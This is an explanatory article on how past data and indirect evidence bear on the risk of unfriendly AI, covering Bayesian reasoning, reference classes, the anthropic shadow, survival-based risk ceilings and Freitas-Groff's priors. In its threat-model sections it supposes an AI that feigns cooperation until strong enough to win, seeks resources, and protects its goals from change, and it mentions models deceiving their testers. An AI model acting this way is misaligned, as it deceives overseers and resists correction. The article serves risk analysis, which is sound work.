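# Past data and indirect evidence on the threat from unfriendly AI

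## Why ordinary risk statistics do not answer the question

An unfriendly AI is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that is capable enough to shape the world's future and has goals that conflict with human survival or human control. As far as anyone can tell, nobody has built one, and no AI system has caused a global catastrophe. Researchers therefore cannot estimate the likelihood of such a catastrophe by counting past cases, as an actuary would. They have instead looked for evidence in humanity's long survival, the history of earlier inventions, surveys and forecasting contests, and the behaviour of existing AI systems. Drawing conclusions from this evidence requires a little probability theory and some choices that the theory leaves open.

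The term goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI who co-founded the non-profit Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) used "Friendly AI" to mean producing actions that benefit humans and do not harm them, in systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. He called systems that fail this test "unFriendly" and expected most forms of them to cause extinction. A short introduction published the month before, KurzweilAI's *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), applied the same word to the murderous machines of *The Matrix* and *Terminator*, but said Hollywood had the psychology wrong because human-style hostility evolved and would not arise in software by itself. Researchers now mostly use the term "AI alignment" instead, a change that a comment on LessWrong's *Friendly Artificial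 Intelligence* page dates to around 2015.

The threat rests on three claims: developers may build systems far more capable than people, the goals of those systems may not match human goals, and the systems may be able to prevail where the two conflict. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) breaks these claims into theses whose names recur throughout the literature. The orthogonality thesis is that minds with almost any set of preferences are possible, so an intelligent system need not be kind. The complexity of value thesis is that human values take a great deal of information to specify, so an instruction like "make humans happy" will not capture them. Instrumental convergence means that most goals, however odd, give a system reason to acquire matter and energy and to protect its goals from change. The last thesis is that an AI that improves itself might grow in ability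 faster than people can react. The standard example of the threat is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, which would have reason to use the atoms in people's bodies even without any hostility toward them.

A sceptic can accept part of this list. In 2016 Yudkowsky put a version of it to the economist Bryan Caplan in a reply that Caplan (2016) reprinted. Caplan accepted instrumental convergence outright and agreed that AIs are not automatically nice, but he rejected rapid growth in capability. He also thought the conclusion needed a stronger premise, that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being *dangerously* un-nice. He found even that plausible, though only because governments would build such systems on purpose. Finally, he objected that Yudkowsky had spoken of a "possibility" instead of giving a probability with a time frame, which is a fair request but a hard one to meet.

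### What an insurer has

The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* contrasts AI with car insurance, the standard example of a risk estimate that works. An insurer collects the records of drivers similar to the customer. Those drivers are the reference class, the set of past cases chosen as similar enough to be informative, and the share of them who had an accident is the base rate.

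Suppose the insurer has 10,000 drivers from one city, of whom 600 had an accident last year. The base rate is 6%, with a small standard error of √(0.06 × 0.94 / 10,000), or about a quarter of a percentage point. Now suppose the customer is 22. The insurer can narrow the class to the 400 drivers under 25, of whom 60 had an accident, and get 15%, with a standard error of nearly two points. The narrower class fits the customer better but has fewer cases. Insurers make that trade-off every day, and they can check next year's claims to see whether they made it badly.

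There are no past cases of unfriendly AI, but a risk can sometimes be estimated without them. Nobody has recorded an asteroid strike that caused a global catastrophe, yet astronomers can estimate how often one should occur because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from the relation between an impact's energy and its frequency. Small AI failures are also plentiful, but nobody has a similar relation for extrapolating from a chatbot's mistakes to the loss of human control. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) adds that realistic test environments, the obvious substitute for historical data, are intractable as well. *Dark Speculation* (2025) raises the more basic difficulty that analysts need a list of distinct events that can be put into words before they can assign probabilities, and some of the harms from advanced AI may be ones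 that nobody has yet imagined.

The hazard may also begin only above some level of capability that no system has reached. A paperclip-maker too weak to win a conflict would have good reason to cooperate until it was strong enough, so its conduct below that level could look much like the conduct of a harmless machine. Conditions change every year as well. Last year's drivers resemble this year's, while AI systems a few years apart differ in what they can do, in how companies train them and in how much people let them handle unsupervised. And the outcome could end the record. After a crash, the insurer adds a row to the table; after human extinction nobody adds anything, so every civilisation that is around to check its history will find no extinction there, whether the danger was large or small. (How far humanity's survival can still put a bound on the risk is a disputed matter of its own.)

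### What seventy quiet years are worth

Bayes' rule is the standard way to work out how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, one chance for against four chances against. For two competing hypotheses,

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before counting the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. A ratio of 10 multiplies the odds by ten, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged, however vivid the evidence is. Yudkowsky infers in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that very large ratios should almost never occur on both sides of the same question, so when two camps each claim overwhelming evidence, at least one of them has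 misjudged a ratio.

AI has been a research field for about 70 years, counting from the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, and has produced no global catastrophe. If AI research carried a constant 1% chance of catastrophe each year, the chance of getting through 70 years without one would be 0.99^70, or 49.5%, compared with 100% if there were no hazard. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.495, and someone who began by thinking the two hypotheses equally likely should now give the 1% hazard a probability of about 33%. The table repeats this calculation for other hazards, each starting at even odds against no hazard.

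| Hypothesis | Chance of 70 quiet years | Likelihood ratio against "no hazard" | Probability, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 0.06% | 0.0006 | 0.06% |
| 1% a year | 49.5% | 0.495 | 33% |
| 0.1% a year | 93.2% | 0.932 | 48% |
| Hazard begins only above an unreached capability | 100% | 1 | 50% |

The 70 quiet years almost rule out a hazard of 10% a year but are only weak evidence against one of 0.1%. The last row is the relevant one for unfriendly AI. If the danger starts only above a capability that no system has reached, we should expect 70 quiet years, just as we would if there were no danger. The record therefore doesn't favor either hypothesis over the other.

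A record without AI catastrophes can even slightly favour the hypothesis that AI becomes dangerous only above a threshold it has not yet reached. If that hypothesis, a constant 1% annual risk and no risk at all start out equally likely, then after 70 years without a catastrophe the probability of the constant risk falls to about 20%, and the other two rise to about 40% each.

But capability has risen, and the ratio is exactly 1 only if the threshold is certain to lie above the levels already reached. Suppose there are ten levels of capability, the danger is equally likely to begin at any of them, and it would show itself at once. If systems have passed three levels without disaster, that result had a 70% chance under the threshold hypothesis and was certain if there is no hazard, so the ratio is 0.7. Years without disaster at rising levels of capability are therefore some evidence against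 the threshold hypothesis, though weaker evidence if a dangerous system would wait before causing harm.

Caplan had begun the 2016 exchange with an argument of this kind in a post on Econlib. He wrote that unless fears almost always failed to come true, humanity would already be back in the Stone Age or extinct, and that it was "overwhelmingly unlikely that we've gotten lucky a million times in a row." This is a strong argument about hazards that have been present all along, for the reason in the table's first row. Yudkowsky answered that a long run of good outcomes is a surface generalisation, which a known cause can override. If telescopes showed an asteroid on its way, nobody would expect a history of rising living standards to turn it aside. His answer is logically sound, but applying it to unfriendly AI depends entirely on the three claims about capability, goals and power.

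### Getting a number out of no cases

There is a formula that turns a clean record into a probability. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace derived it in the eighteenth century, and it goes by the name of the rule of succession. If an event has occurred *s* times in *n* trials, the chance that it occurs on the next trial is

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

After 70 years with no catastrophes, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 1/72, or about 1.4%, that one will happen in the coming year. The same rule gives about a 50% chance of at least one in the next 70 years.

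Those figures depend mostly on assumptions made before any data are counted. Laplace assumed that every possible value of the unknown chance is equally likely at the start, so with no trials the formula returns 1/2. The 1 in the numerator comes from that assumption. The Jeffreys prior, which statisticians also regard as neutral, gives 0.5/71, or 0.7%, half as much from the same record. The starting date matters more. Someone who thinks only modern chatbots are relevant, and counts from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, has four years without the event and gets 1/6, or 17%. The formula also treats every year as a trial with the same unknown chance, which would be wrong if AI becomes dangerous only above some level of capability. It is reasonable for someone who knows only a process's record, but people know other things about AI, and they disagree about what those things imply.

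### Which past cases count

The choice between 1956 and 2022 is an instance of the reference class problem. A single event belongs to many classes, and different classes give different probabilities, as the philosopher Hans Reichenbach described in 1949 (quoted in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, 2026). The 22-year-old driver also lives in a city, works night shifts and owns a red car. Philosophers used to treat this as a defect of frequentism, the view that a probability is a frequency in some class. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) argues that the other main interpretations of probability have their own versions of the problem, including the view that probabilities are personal degrees of belief.

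*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* denies that the reference class problem is a real problem. It holds that people construct probabilities with models, so choosing the right class could never reveal a single true one. That may well resolve the metaphysical puzzle, but a government with two models that give different probabilities still has to decide which to act on. Insurers avoid this difficulty because they make many predictions at once, whereas the arrival of very capable AI is a single case. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can keep the problem small across a large number of cases, but that no purely statistical tool solves it for one case alone.

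Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studied forecasting skill for two decades, defends using reference classes even for events that look unique. Greece's possible exit from the euro had no precedent in 2015, but it could be classed as a failed negotiation, a state leaving an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* quotes him on this and replies that extinction from AI resembles past events much less than a currency crisis does. The essay concludes that there is no reference class for extinction from AI, but concedes that this is "a matter of degree, not kind". That concession seems right, so distant comparisons may still provide a little evidence.

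### Outside and inside views

A forecast that starts from a reference class and ignores the particulars takes the outside view, while an inside view works from particulars such as the parts of the process, what drives them and how they might interact. The terms come from psychology, where the outside view has a good record. *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (Yudkowsky, 2010) describes experiments in which people who planned their Christmas shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, and people who simply named a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. Japanese students expected to hand in essays ten days before the deadline but handed them in one day before. When asked, the students said they had finished similar work one day before the deadline in the past, but they had not used this in their forecasts.

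Yudkowsky accepts these results but disputes that they extend to self-improving AI. He compares each essay to another ball from a barrel that has already yielded hundreds of similar balls, and self-improving AI to a ball from a different barrel. He also points out that people who claim to take the outside view of self-improving AI keep choosing different reference classes and reaching different answers, which he calls "reference class tennis". He had made a stronger claim in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (Yudkowsky 2005), a mailing-list exchange with the economist Robin Hanson. There he said that the outside view needs data close to independent draws from one distribution, and that no past situation is similar enough to AI to supply such data. Hanson replied that the article they were discussing set no such condition.

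Replying to the 2010 essay, Hanson called the two views ends of a continuum, which is probably a better description. Forecasters near the outside end use surface features whose value is widely known, while those near the inside end use ideas about hidden workings and longer chains of inference. Longer chains have more steps that could be wrong, and the ideas in them may not have been tested elsewhere. Surface patterns have a different weakness, which economists call the Lucas critique. For years, inflation and unemployment in the United States had moved in opposite directions. When the Federal Reserve tried to use this pattern by accepting more inflation for more jobs, employers and workers changed their expectations and the pattern shifted. It had depended on the policy in place when economists observed it. Patterns in the history of technology may similarly depend on humans having done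 all the inventing.

### Indirect evidence, and evidence of what

Direct evidence on a risk consists of observations of the outcome itself, or of its absence in circumstances where it could have happened. There is almost no direct evidence on unfriendly AI. Indirect evidence consists of observations of something else that an argument connects to the outcome, such as an earlier technology, an expert's opinion, or a present-day model that deceives its testers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that estimates of existential risk from AI rely heavily on theoretical argument and expert judgment, and that there is no standard method for producing them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds that most work on catastrophic AI risk is still qualitative, and that analysts dispute both the structure of the scenarios and the values to put into them.

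Weak evidence can still add up. Five independent observations, each twice as likely if the threat is real as if it is not, have a joint likelihood ratio of 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32, enough to raise a probability of 1% to 24%. Multiplying the ratios this way is valid only if the observations are independent. If they are the opinions of five people who found the same essay persuasive, the joint ratio may be hardly more than 2, which would raise the 1% to only about 2%.

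Estimates also differ in the outcome they cover. An AI catastrophe is an AI-caused event in which more than 10% of living people die within five years, which today would mean over 800 million deaths. Extinction is the end of humanity, though one forecasting tournament defined it as a population below 5,000. Disempowerment is a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future, whether or not humanity also dies out. These categories overlap, but an event can fit one without fitting another. A plague that a terrorist designed with an obedient AI could be a catastrophe without involving unfriendly AI. Disempowerment might happen without any deaths, and an extinction that took a century might never meet the five-year test for a catastrophe.

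Some survey questions combine two of the outcomes. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted that wording for an audience at Harvard. A respondent who thinks extinction very unlikely but a loss of control quite likely would, without contradiction, give a high probability for the combined outcome and a low one for extinction alone.

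## Humanity's record of survival

Extinction has the longest record of not happening among the outcomes that unfriendly AI might cause. Caplan appeals loosely to that record when he remarks that people could hardly have been lucky a million times in a row. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) similarly used the age of the human species to calculate an upper limit on the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes. The usual alternative is to estimate the risk from each hazard, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, and add up the results, but nobody can be sure that the list of hazards is complete. A limit based on survival also covers natural hazards nobody has thought of.

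### From survival to a ceiling on the risk

The calculation assumes a constant rate of extinction μ, which for small values is practically the same as the chance of extinction in any one year. The chance that a species lasts at least *t* years is then

e^(−μt)

Anatomically modern human fossils from Ethiopia are about 195,000 years old, so take *t* as 200,000. With a rate of 1 in 100 million a year, a species would almost certainly last that long (99.8%). With a rate of 1 in 10,000 it would have less than one chance in 100 million. Somewhere in between lies a rate that makes the actual record too improbable to believe, and the authors' strictest choice for "too improbable" was one in a million:

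e^(−200,000μ) = 1/1,000,000

μ = ln(1,000,000) / 200,000 = 13.8 / 200,000 = 0.000069

The ceiling on extinction risk is about 1 in 14,000 a year. A cutoff of one in ten replaces 13.8 with 2.3 and lowers the ceiling to 1 in 87,000, but gives less confidence in it. Starting the record earlier also lowers the ceiling.

| Start of the record | Length in years | Ceiling, one-in-ten cutoff | Ceiling, one-in-a-million cutoff |
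|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern humans, Moroccan fossils | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| The genus *Homo* | 2,000,000 | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

An annual risk of 1 in 14,000 comes to 1 − e^(−0.0069), or about 0.7%, over a century. An annual risk of 1 in 87,000 comes to about 0.1% over the same period, and 1 in 870,000 to about 0.01%. These are upper bounds, so a best guess should be lower. Laplace's rule, applied to 200,000 years without the event, gives a probability of 1 in 200,002 for the coming year.

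Other data are consistent with these ceilings. Fossil estimates for mammals run up to about 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, well under the 1 in 14,000 ceiling, and *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. By a generous count, there have been 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or one every 30 million. Supervolcanoes are the awkward case, because one estimate puts eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres at one every 17,000 years, which is close to the highest ceiling in the table. But such eruptions probably do not threaten the whole species. The largest of the past two million years was at Toba in Indonesia 74,000 years ago, and archaeologists find that human communities in South Africa thrived both before and after it.

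### The catastrophes nobody could have seen

Humanity's long record of survival may not show that the danger was small, because survivors would find such a record however great the danger was. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, made a similar point about the whole planet. They argued that life's survival on Earth for nearly four billion years does not by itself show that sterilising catastrophes are rare. Even if such catastrophes struck a typical region of space every 10,000 years, any observers would still find themselves on one of the few planets that had escaped, with a long, quiet past but a poor future.

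Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, gave the effect its name and tried to measure it. The anthropic shadow is the set of past catastrophes that nobody could observe, because they would have left no observers. In their example an eruption like Toba has a 50% chance of occurring in a million years, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving one. Picture 1,000 planets in this position. On 500 there is no eruption and people are still around. On the other 500 there is an eruption, and people remain on only 50. That leaves 550 planets with geologists, of which 50, or one in 11, have an eruption in their past. The true chance is one in two, 5.5 times as high. Writing *P* for the chance of the catastrophe and *Q* for the chance of surviving it, the factor is

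(1 − *P* + *PQ*) / *Q*

and it grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero. For events that nobody could survive, the three authors concluded that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

Tegmark and Bostrom proposed a way around the problem. If catastrophes often sterilised regions of space, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before their region was sterilised. Earth formed rather late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, so they derived a limit of one sterilising catastrophe per billion years, with 99.9% confidence. Kent (2005), in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, objected that most catastrophes can only destroy a planet that already exists. An asteroid that passed through this part of space ten billion years ago did not affect Earth's chances of survival. A late planet then has the same chance of lasting its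 first few billion years as an early one, and its formation date is not evidence of how often catastrophes occur. This objection seems right for asteroids and supernovae. The limit then holds at most for something like vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of the state of empty space that would also prevent later planets from forming.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues instead built the shadow into their model. They supposed that after *Homo sapiens* appears, some further step, such as the origin of language, writing or science, has to happen before anyone can examine the record. Then they asked how probable a 200,000-year record is, given that the species survived long enough to take that step. In the simplest version, the step has the same chance of happening every year. In another, the chance rises over time, and in a third, several random steps have to happen in sequence. In the last, the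 step takes a fixed number of years.

When the step is a matter of luck, the correction is small. Even if the step would normally take billions of years, the 1 in 14,000 ceiling rises only to about 1 in 12,000, and the 1 in 87,000 ceiling to about 1 in 53,000. Suppose extinction normally came within 1,000 years and the step normally took a million. The rare species that managed the step would nearly always have done so early, after about 1,000 years, so its scientists would look back on a short history. Humans have survived for 200,000 years, which makes such a high extinction rate very hard to believe. The same reasoning applies when the chance of the step rises over time or when several steps are needed, as long as an early start remains reasonably possible.

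A fixed waiting time removes that possibility. If every species needs exactly τ years before it can do science, then every scientist finds at least τ years of survival, whatever the danger was, and only the years after τ count:

e^(−μ(t − τ))

If τ is 195,000 years, 5,000 years of evidence remain, and the one-in-a-million ceiling rises from 1 in 14,000 a year to about 1 in 360. If τ is 200,000 years, there is no ceiling. The rising-chance and several-step versions approach the same result if the rise is very steep or there are very many steps.

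A fixed waiting time seems implausible, and some archaeological evidence supports this view. Art and advanced tools were widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, but some African communities had them as early as 164,000 years ago. This gap of more than 100,000 years suggests that human groups did not follow a rigid timetable. Comparison with other mammals also helps, because people would be here to observe antelope extinctions whether they were common or rare.

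### Thomas's case against the shadow

Teruji Thomas, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that no correction was ever needed. He starts from the standard Bayesian idea that what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, and whether they could easily have had different evidence does not matter in itself. On this view, long survival is a sign of low risk even for people who were bound to observe it.

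He starts with an easier case, in which Jacob flips a coin many times to learn how often it lands heads. Jacob's dog sometimes barks when it sees heads, with a known probability each time, but this time it never barks. Once Jacob has counted the heads, the dog's silence gives him no further evidence about the coin, because the chance of silence depends only on that count and on how likely the dog is to bark at heads. In the analogy, heads are supervolcanic eruptions and barks are eruptions that end all life. By the same reasoning, someone who has counted the past eruptions should take their frequency at face value.

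Suppose the chance of surviving an eruption is still 10%, and geologists find one eruption in the past 11 periods. The observed frequency is 1 in 11, and correcting for the shadow would raise the estimate to 1 in 2. The table compares these two hypotheses.

| Evidence | Probability if eruptions have a 1 in 11 chance | Probability if they have a 1 in 2 chance | Which hypothesis it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
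| Life lasts all 11 periods | 39% | 0.14% | 1 in 11, by 281 to 1 |
| Exactly one eruption, given that life lasted | 9.9% | 39% | 1 in 2, by 3.9 to 1 |
| Both together | 3.9% | 0.054% | 1 in 11, by 72 to 1 |

The second row is the anthropic shadow, which is a real effect because, among survivors, a single eruption is evidence for the higher rate. Thomas objects that Ćirković and colleagues leave out the first row, which is much stronger evidence for the lower rate. Together, the two rows give 72 to 1 in favour of the lower rate, the same as Jacob would get from one head in 11 flips with no dog in the room.

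Defenders of the anthropic shadow think it matters that a coin flip, unlike an eruption, cannot kill the observer. In response, Thomas imagines Jill, who studies Earth's geology from the safety of Mars. Jill might have found Earth dead, so for her its survival is plainly evidence about the eruption rate. Jack lives on Earth and knows everything Jill knows, including the geological record, the odds of surviving an eruption, and the fact that both of them exist. They differ only in that he can think "I am Jack" and she can think "I am Jill", and Thomas sees no reason why either thought should be more probable at one eruption rate than at another. Jack should therefore reach the same estimate of the rate as Jill.

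The same reasoning undoes the correction in the 2019 model. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues took it as given that humans survived long enough to become observers, and asked what the rest of the record adds. But surviving that long is evidence of a low extinction rate. When Thomas includes that evidence, the adjusted formula becomes the original e^(−μt) multiplied by a constant, so the ceiling returns to 1 in 14,000, even with a fixed waiting time.

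### Whether the argument succeeds

In his argument, Thomas assumes that people in ordinary circumstances should match their expectations to known chances, even when the outcome affects how many people will ever exist. Some theories of how to reason about one's own place in the world conflict with this assumption. Thomas finds it compelling but expects it to be controversial.

The disagreement matters less here than one might fear. Suppose the world lasts at most two years, with one person alive in each, and the risk of its ending after the first year is either 50% or 10%, equally likely at the start. By Bayes' rule, someone who finds that it is year two should lower the probability that the risk was 50% to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9), or 36%. Two well-known rival rules for such cases give the same answer. Under the self-sampling assumption, people reason as if they were picked at random from everyone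 who actually exists. The self-indication assumption gives extra weight to worlds with more people. The two rules give different answers when the world might last longer, but that dispute concerns how much future to expect, and survival still counts as evidence under both.

Crisford (2022), in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, had reached much the same conclusion using a game with two guns. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, pulls the trigger and lives, then must choose a gun for a second round. Players who keep the same gun survive both rounds about half the time, while players who switch survive both about once in 1,000 games. Survivors should therefore keep their gun, but they would have no reason to prefer it if surviving had taught them nothing. A commenter, Jonas Moss, had argued that survivors must treat their own existence as given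 and so learn nothing about the gun. After some discussion, Moss agreed that this looked incoherent once the player has to act, and withdrew the argument.

The remaining version of the shadow depends on the size of the universe. *Are There Many Worlds?* (2014) argues that in a large enough universe people will typically see a lower rate of past catastrophe than the true one. If there are countless inhabited planets, some will have observers with long quiet histories at almost any rate of catastrophe, so the existence of such observers is little evidence of the true rate. Crisford accepts this but points out that the shadow also requires the assumption that people should regard themselves as random picks from observers *at the same stage of history* on every planet. If people who lived earlier are included, long survival is evidence of safety again. Nobody has explained what "the same stage"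 would mean for an alien species, and a correction that appears only under such a particular choice is a poor reason to discard 200,000 years of data. Thomas's conclusion looks sound for practical purposes, though it is less secure in a very large universe than the coin case makes it seem.

### Why the ceiling does not reach AI

None of this gives reassurance about unfriendly AI. The ceiling applies only to hazards that have stayed constant or declined over human history, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say that it cannot rule out much higher risks from modern sources. They list artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, among the possible dangers of future technology. People lived for 200,000 years without computers and would have survived those years equally well whether advanced AI is harmless or deadly, so their survival has a likelihood ratio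 of exactly 1. Thomas's argument cannot change that, because it shows only that people may trust the record about the hazards it contains.

The distant past is informative about some man-made dangers because they have a natural counterpart. Particle accelerators are the standard example. Cosmic rays have been producing violent collisions for billions of years, so if such collisions could destroy planets, they would have been doing so all along. Disease is an intermediate case. Someone who puts the yearly risk of extinction from a natural disease at 1 in 1,000 has to believe that modern conditions, such as air travel, have multiplied the old risk by at least 14, or by at least 870 if the lowest ceiling on that risk is right. AI has no earlier natural risk to use as a baseline.

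The one exception is unfriendly AI built by aliens. Tegmark and Bostrom's list of doomsday scenarios includes "annihilation by a hostile space-colonizing robot race". Earth's long survival is some evidence that such machines seldom arrive, but it has no bearing on how AI built by humans would behave.

The ceiling on natural risk indirectly shows where any large risk must come from. Someone who believes that humanity has a 5% chance of extinction this century can attribute at most 0.7 percentage points of that to nature, even on the most cautious figure, and must attribute the rest to human activities. But this only divides up a total that the person already believes in, and does not help judge whether 5% is reasonable.

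### The years since 1945

Humanity has now lived for 81 years with nuclear weapons, a man-made danger on a global scale. The survival formula works for this record too, but 81 years is too short to set a low ceiling on the risk. At the one-in-ten cutoff, the ceiling is 2.3 / 81, or about 2.8% a year. A risk that high, continued for a century, would mean a 94% chance of extinction. At that level of confidence, the record since 1945 is therefore compatible with almost any estimate of extinction risk over the next century except near certainty.

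President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 at "somewhere between one out of three and even". Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suppose that one nuclear war in 1,000 would lead to extinction. Even with the lower of Kennedy's odds, the extinction risk for that year comes to 1 in 3,000, more than four times their highest upper bound for all natural causes combined. Both inputs are guesses, and the second has almost no evidence to support it, but the calculation illustrates how easily a man-made hazard could exceed the natural ones.

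*Nuclear Fine-Tuning* argues from the list of nuclear close calls that the absence of a global nuclear catastrophe does not show the risk was low, since there may be many worlds and survivors would be in the lucky ones. Even by the formula of Ćirković and colleagues, however, this anthropic shadow should be slight if most nuclear wars leave people alive to remember them. With a one-in-three chance of war and a 99.9% chance that humanity survives it, the correction is less than a tenth of one percent. It would be larger for someone who counts surviving people instead of surviving worlds. The absence of nuclear war is therefore evidence about how dangerous the crises were. If there had been ten independent crises, each with a one-in-three chance of war, the chance of avoiding war in all of them would have been under 2%. At 1% each, it would have been about 90%. The absence of war thus favours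 the 1% estimate over the one-in-three estimate by about 50 to 1, although a few of the crises could still have been as dangerous as Kennedy thought.

Eight decades of nuclear restraint are good evidence that people can hold a terrible weapon without using it, but only very weak evidence about a machine that people might fail to control. The leaders who held nuclear weapons controlled them and had every reason to fear using them. An unfriendly AI might have nothing to fear from a conflict that it expected to win.

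## Past inventions, new species and other comparisons

People have had good reason to think that many things might end humanity, including nuclear weapons, engineered plagues and asteroids. Another comparison comes from biology, where animals have died out after a cleverer species arrived. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) is the most thorough attempt to turn such comparisons into numbers. It collects dozens of past frequencies and estimates what each would imply about superhuman AI for someone who knew nothing else about it. These estimates are priors, which anyone with more specific evidence should adjust.

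Freitas-Groff's priors for AI-caused human extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with an average of about 0.03% or 4%, depending on the kind of average. His priors for AI control of the resources humans now have are much higher, from 5% to 60%, with averages of 16% and 26%. The collection won a second prize in a contest that Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, held to find challenges to its views on AI. Schukraft, in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, warned that the judges did not endorse everything in the winning entries, and Freitas-Groff himself calls the work rough.

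### How he chose and averaged the cases

Freitas-Groff looked for sets of past events to which the arrival of superhuman AI would plausibly belong. For each set, he measured how often the event caused extinction (or a failure that could stand in for it), what share of the available resources the newcomer took over, or both. He calculated most of these figures for the first ten years, the first fifty years and the whole life of the invention or species.

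He started with equal weights and cut them where two measurements were nearly duplicates. He also departed from equal weights where he thought a comparison was especially good or bad. The largest weight went to species that were much more capable than those around them, and the next largest to known extinction threats. These are the results over fifty years:

| Comparison | What it measures | Range | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
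|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known extinction threats | Extinction | 0 to 0.056% | 0.0054% | 0.00037% |
| Threatening inventions | Extinction | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Newly capable species | Extinction | 0 to 67% | 6.7% | 0.52% |
| AI incidents | Extinction | 0 to 0.10% | 0.072% | 0.14% |
| Product defects | Serious defect | near 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% | 0.065% |
| Newly capable species | Control of resources | near 0 to 50% | 6.0% | 0.014% |
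| States and companies | Control of resources | 4.7% to 50% | 20% | 29% |
| Automation | Share of the economy | 34% to 69% | 30.5% | 56% |
| Major inventions | Transformation of the world | 1.3% to 17.8% | 13.7% | 9.2% |

The same extinction figures average 0.03% with the geometric mean and 4% with the arithmetic mean. Suppose one comparison gives a probability of 1 in 10 and another gives 1 in 100,000. Their arithmetic mean is 5%. The geometric mean, which multiplies the odds and takes the square root, is only 0.1%, because one very small number lowers it greatly. If a weight is the probability that a comparison is the right guide, the arithmetic mean is the correct one. Someone who thinks there is an even chance that AI resembles the first case should put the overall probability at 5% or more, since half of 1 in 10 is already 5%. On that reading, Freitas-Groff's data support the 4% much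 better than the 0.03%.

Two figures in the table cannot be right, because an average must lie between the minimum and the maximum. The geometric mean for AI incidents is above the maximum, which appears to be the ten-year figure. The fifty-year maximum would be about 0.5%. The arithmetic mean for automation is below the minimum, so the average of 16% for AI control is probably too low.

That average counts machines as having control even when they run most of the economy on people's behalf, so it covers much more than disempowerment. It also mixes shares with probabilities, so 20% could mean that AI is certain to take a fifth of everything or that it has a one-in-five chance of taking it all. Freitas-Groff suggests that the combined risk of extinction and permanent disempowerment lies somewhere between his two ranges.

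The comparisons vary widely in quality. For known extinction threats, he used only estimates supported by some data, such as the frequency of large asteroids. The maximum of 0.056% comes from bioterrorism, where a curve fitted to past attacks gives a yearly chance of about 1 in 90,000 that an attack kills eight billion people. He expects this class to understate the danger from AI, since killing everyone is hard to do by accident and easier for something that pursues a goal. But experts have examined these threats closely and confirmed that they could kill on that scale, which nobody has done for AI.

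The collection includes states and companies because they combine many minds and can do things no individual can. Government spending is 44% of the American economy, and companies hold more than half of the world's assets by one count. Freitas-Groff halved such figures in case AI would accumulate resources as slowly as states did. The weakness, as he points out, is that states and companies are made of people, who hand over resources partly because they get something back.

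Data on AI incidents are hardly usable for estimating this threat. One analysis fitted several standard curves to the deaths recorded in a public database of AI failures and used them to estimate the chance of eight billion deaths. Most of the curves gave zero, and the one with the heaviest tail gave up to 1 in 10,000 a year. None passed a statistical test of fit, so the estimate depends on which curve one chooses. The analysis does usefully show how small risks add up. If each of 1,000 AI systems had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9999^1000, or 9.5%. Real systems share designs and safeguards, so their risks are not independent, but the overall risk still grows with the number of systems.

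There is good data on product defects, but it is only weakly connected to the risk from unfriendly AI. Manufacturers recall 58.5% of car models at some point within fifty years, and 32% of new drugs turn out to have a safety problem after they reach the market, though regulators and makers withdraw only 1.35% for that reason. To estimate the risk of extinction from these rates, one has to assume how many defects in a superhuman AI would kill everyone, which is most of what one is trying to estimate.

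### The clean record of frightening inventions

Freitas-Groff also went through a list of historic inventions and picked out those that might have looked capable of causing something like extinction. None did. To turn that record into a probability he used a beta distribution, a standard way of expressing an opinion about an unknown chance as if it came from earlier trials. Beta(*a*, *b*) has the same effect as having already seen *a* disasters and *b* escapes. After *n* more escapes and no disasters, the estimate is

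*a* / (*a* + *b* + *n*)

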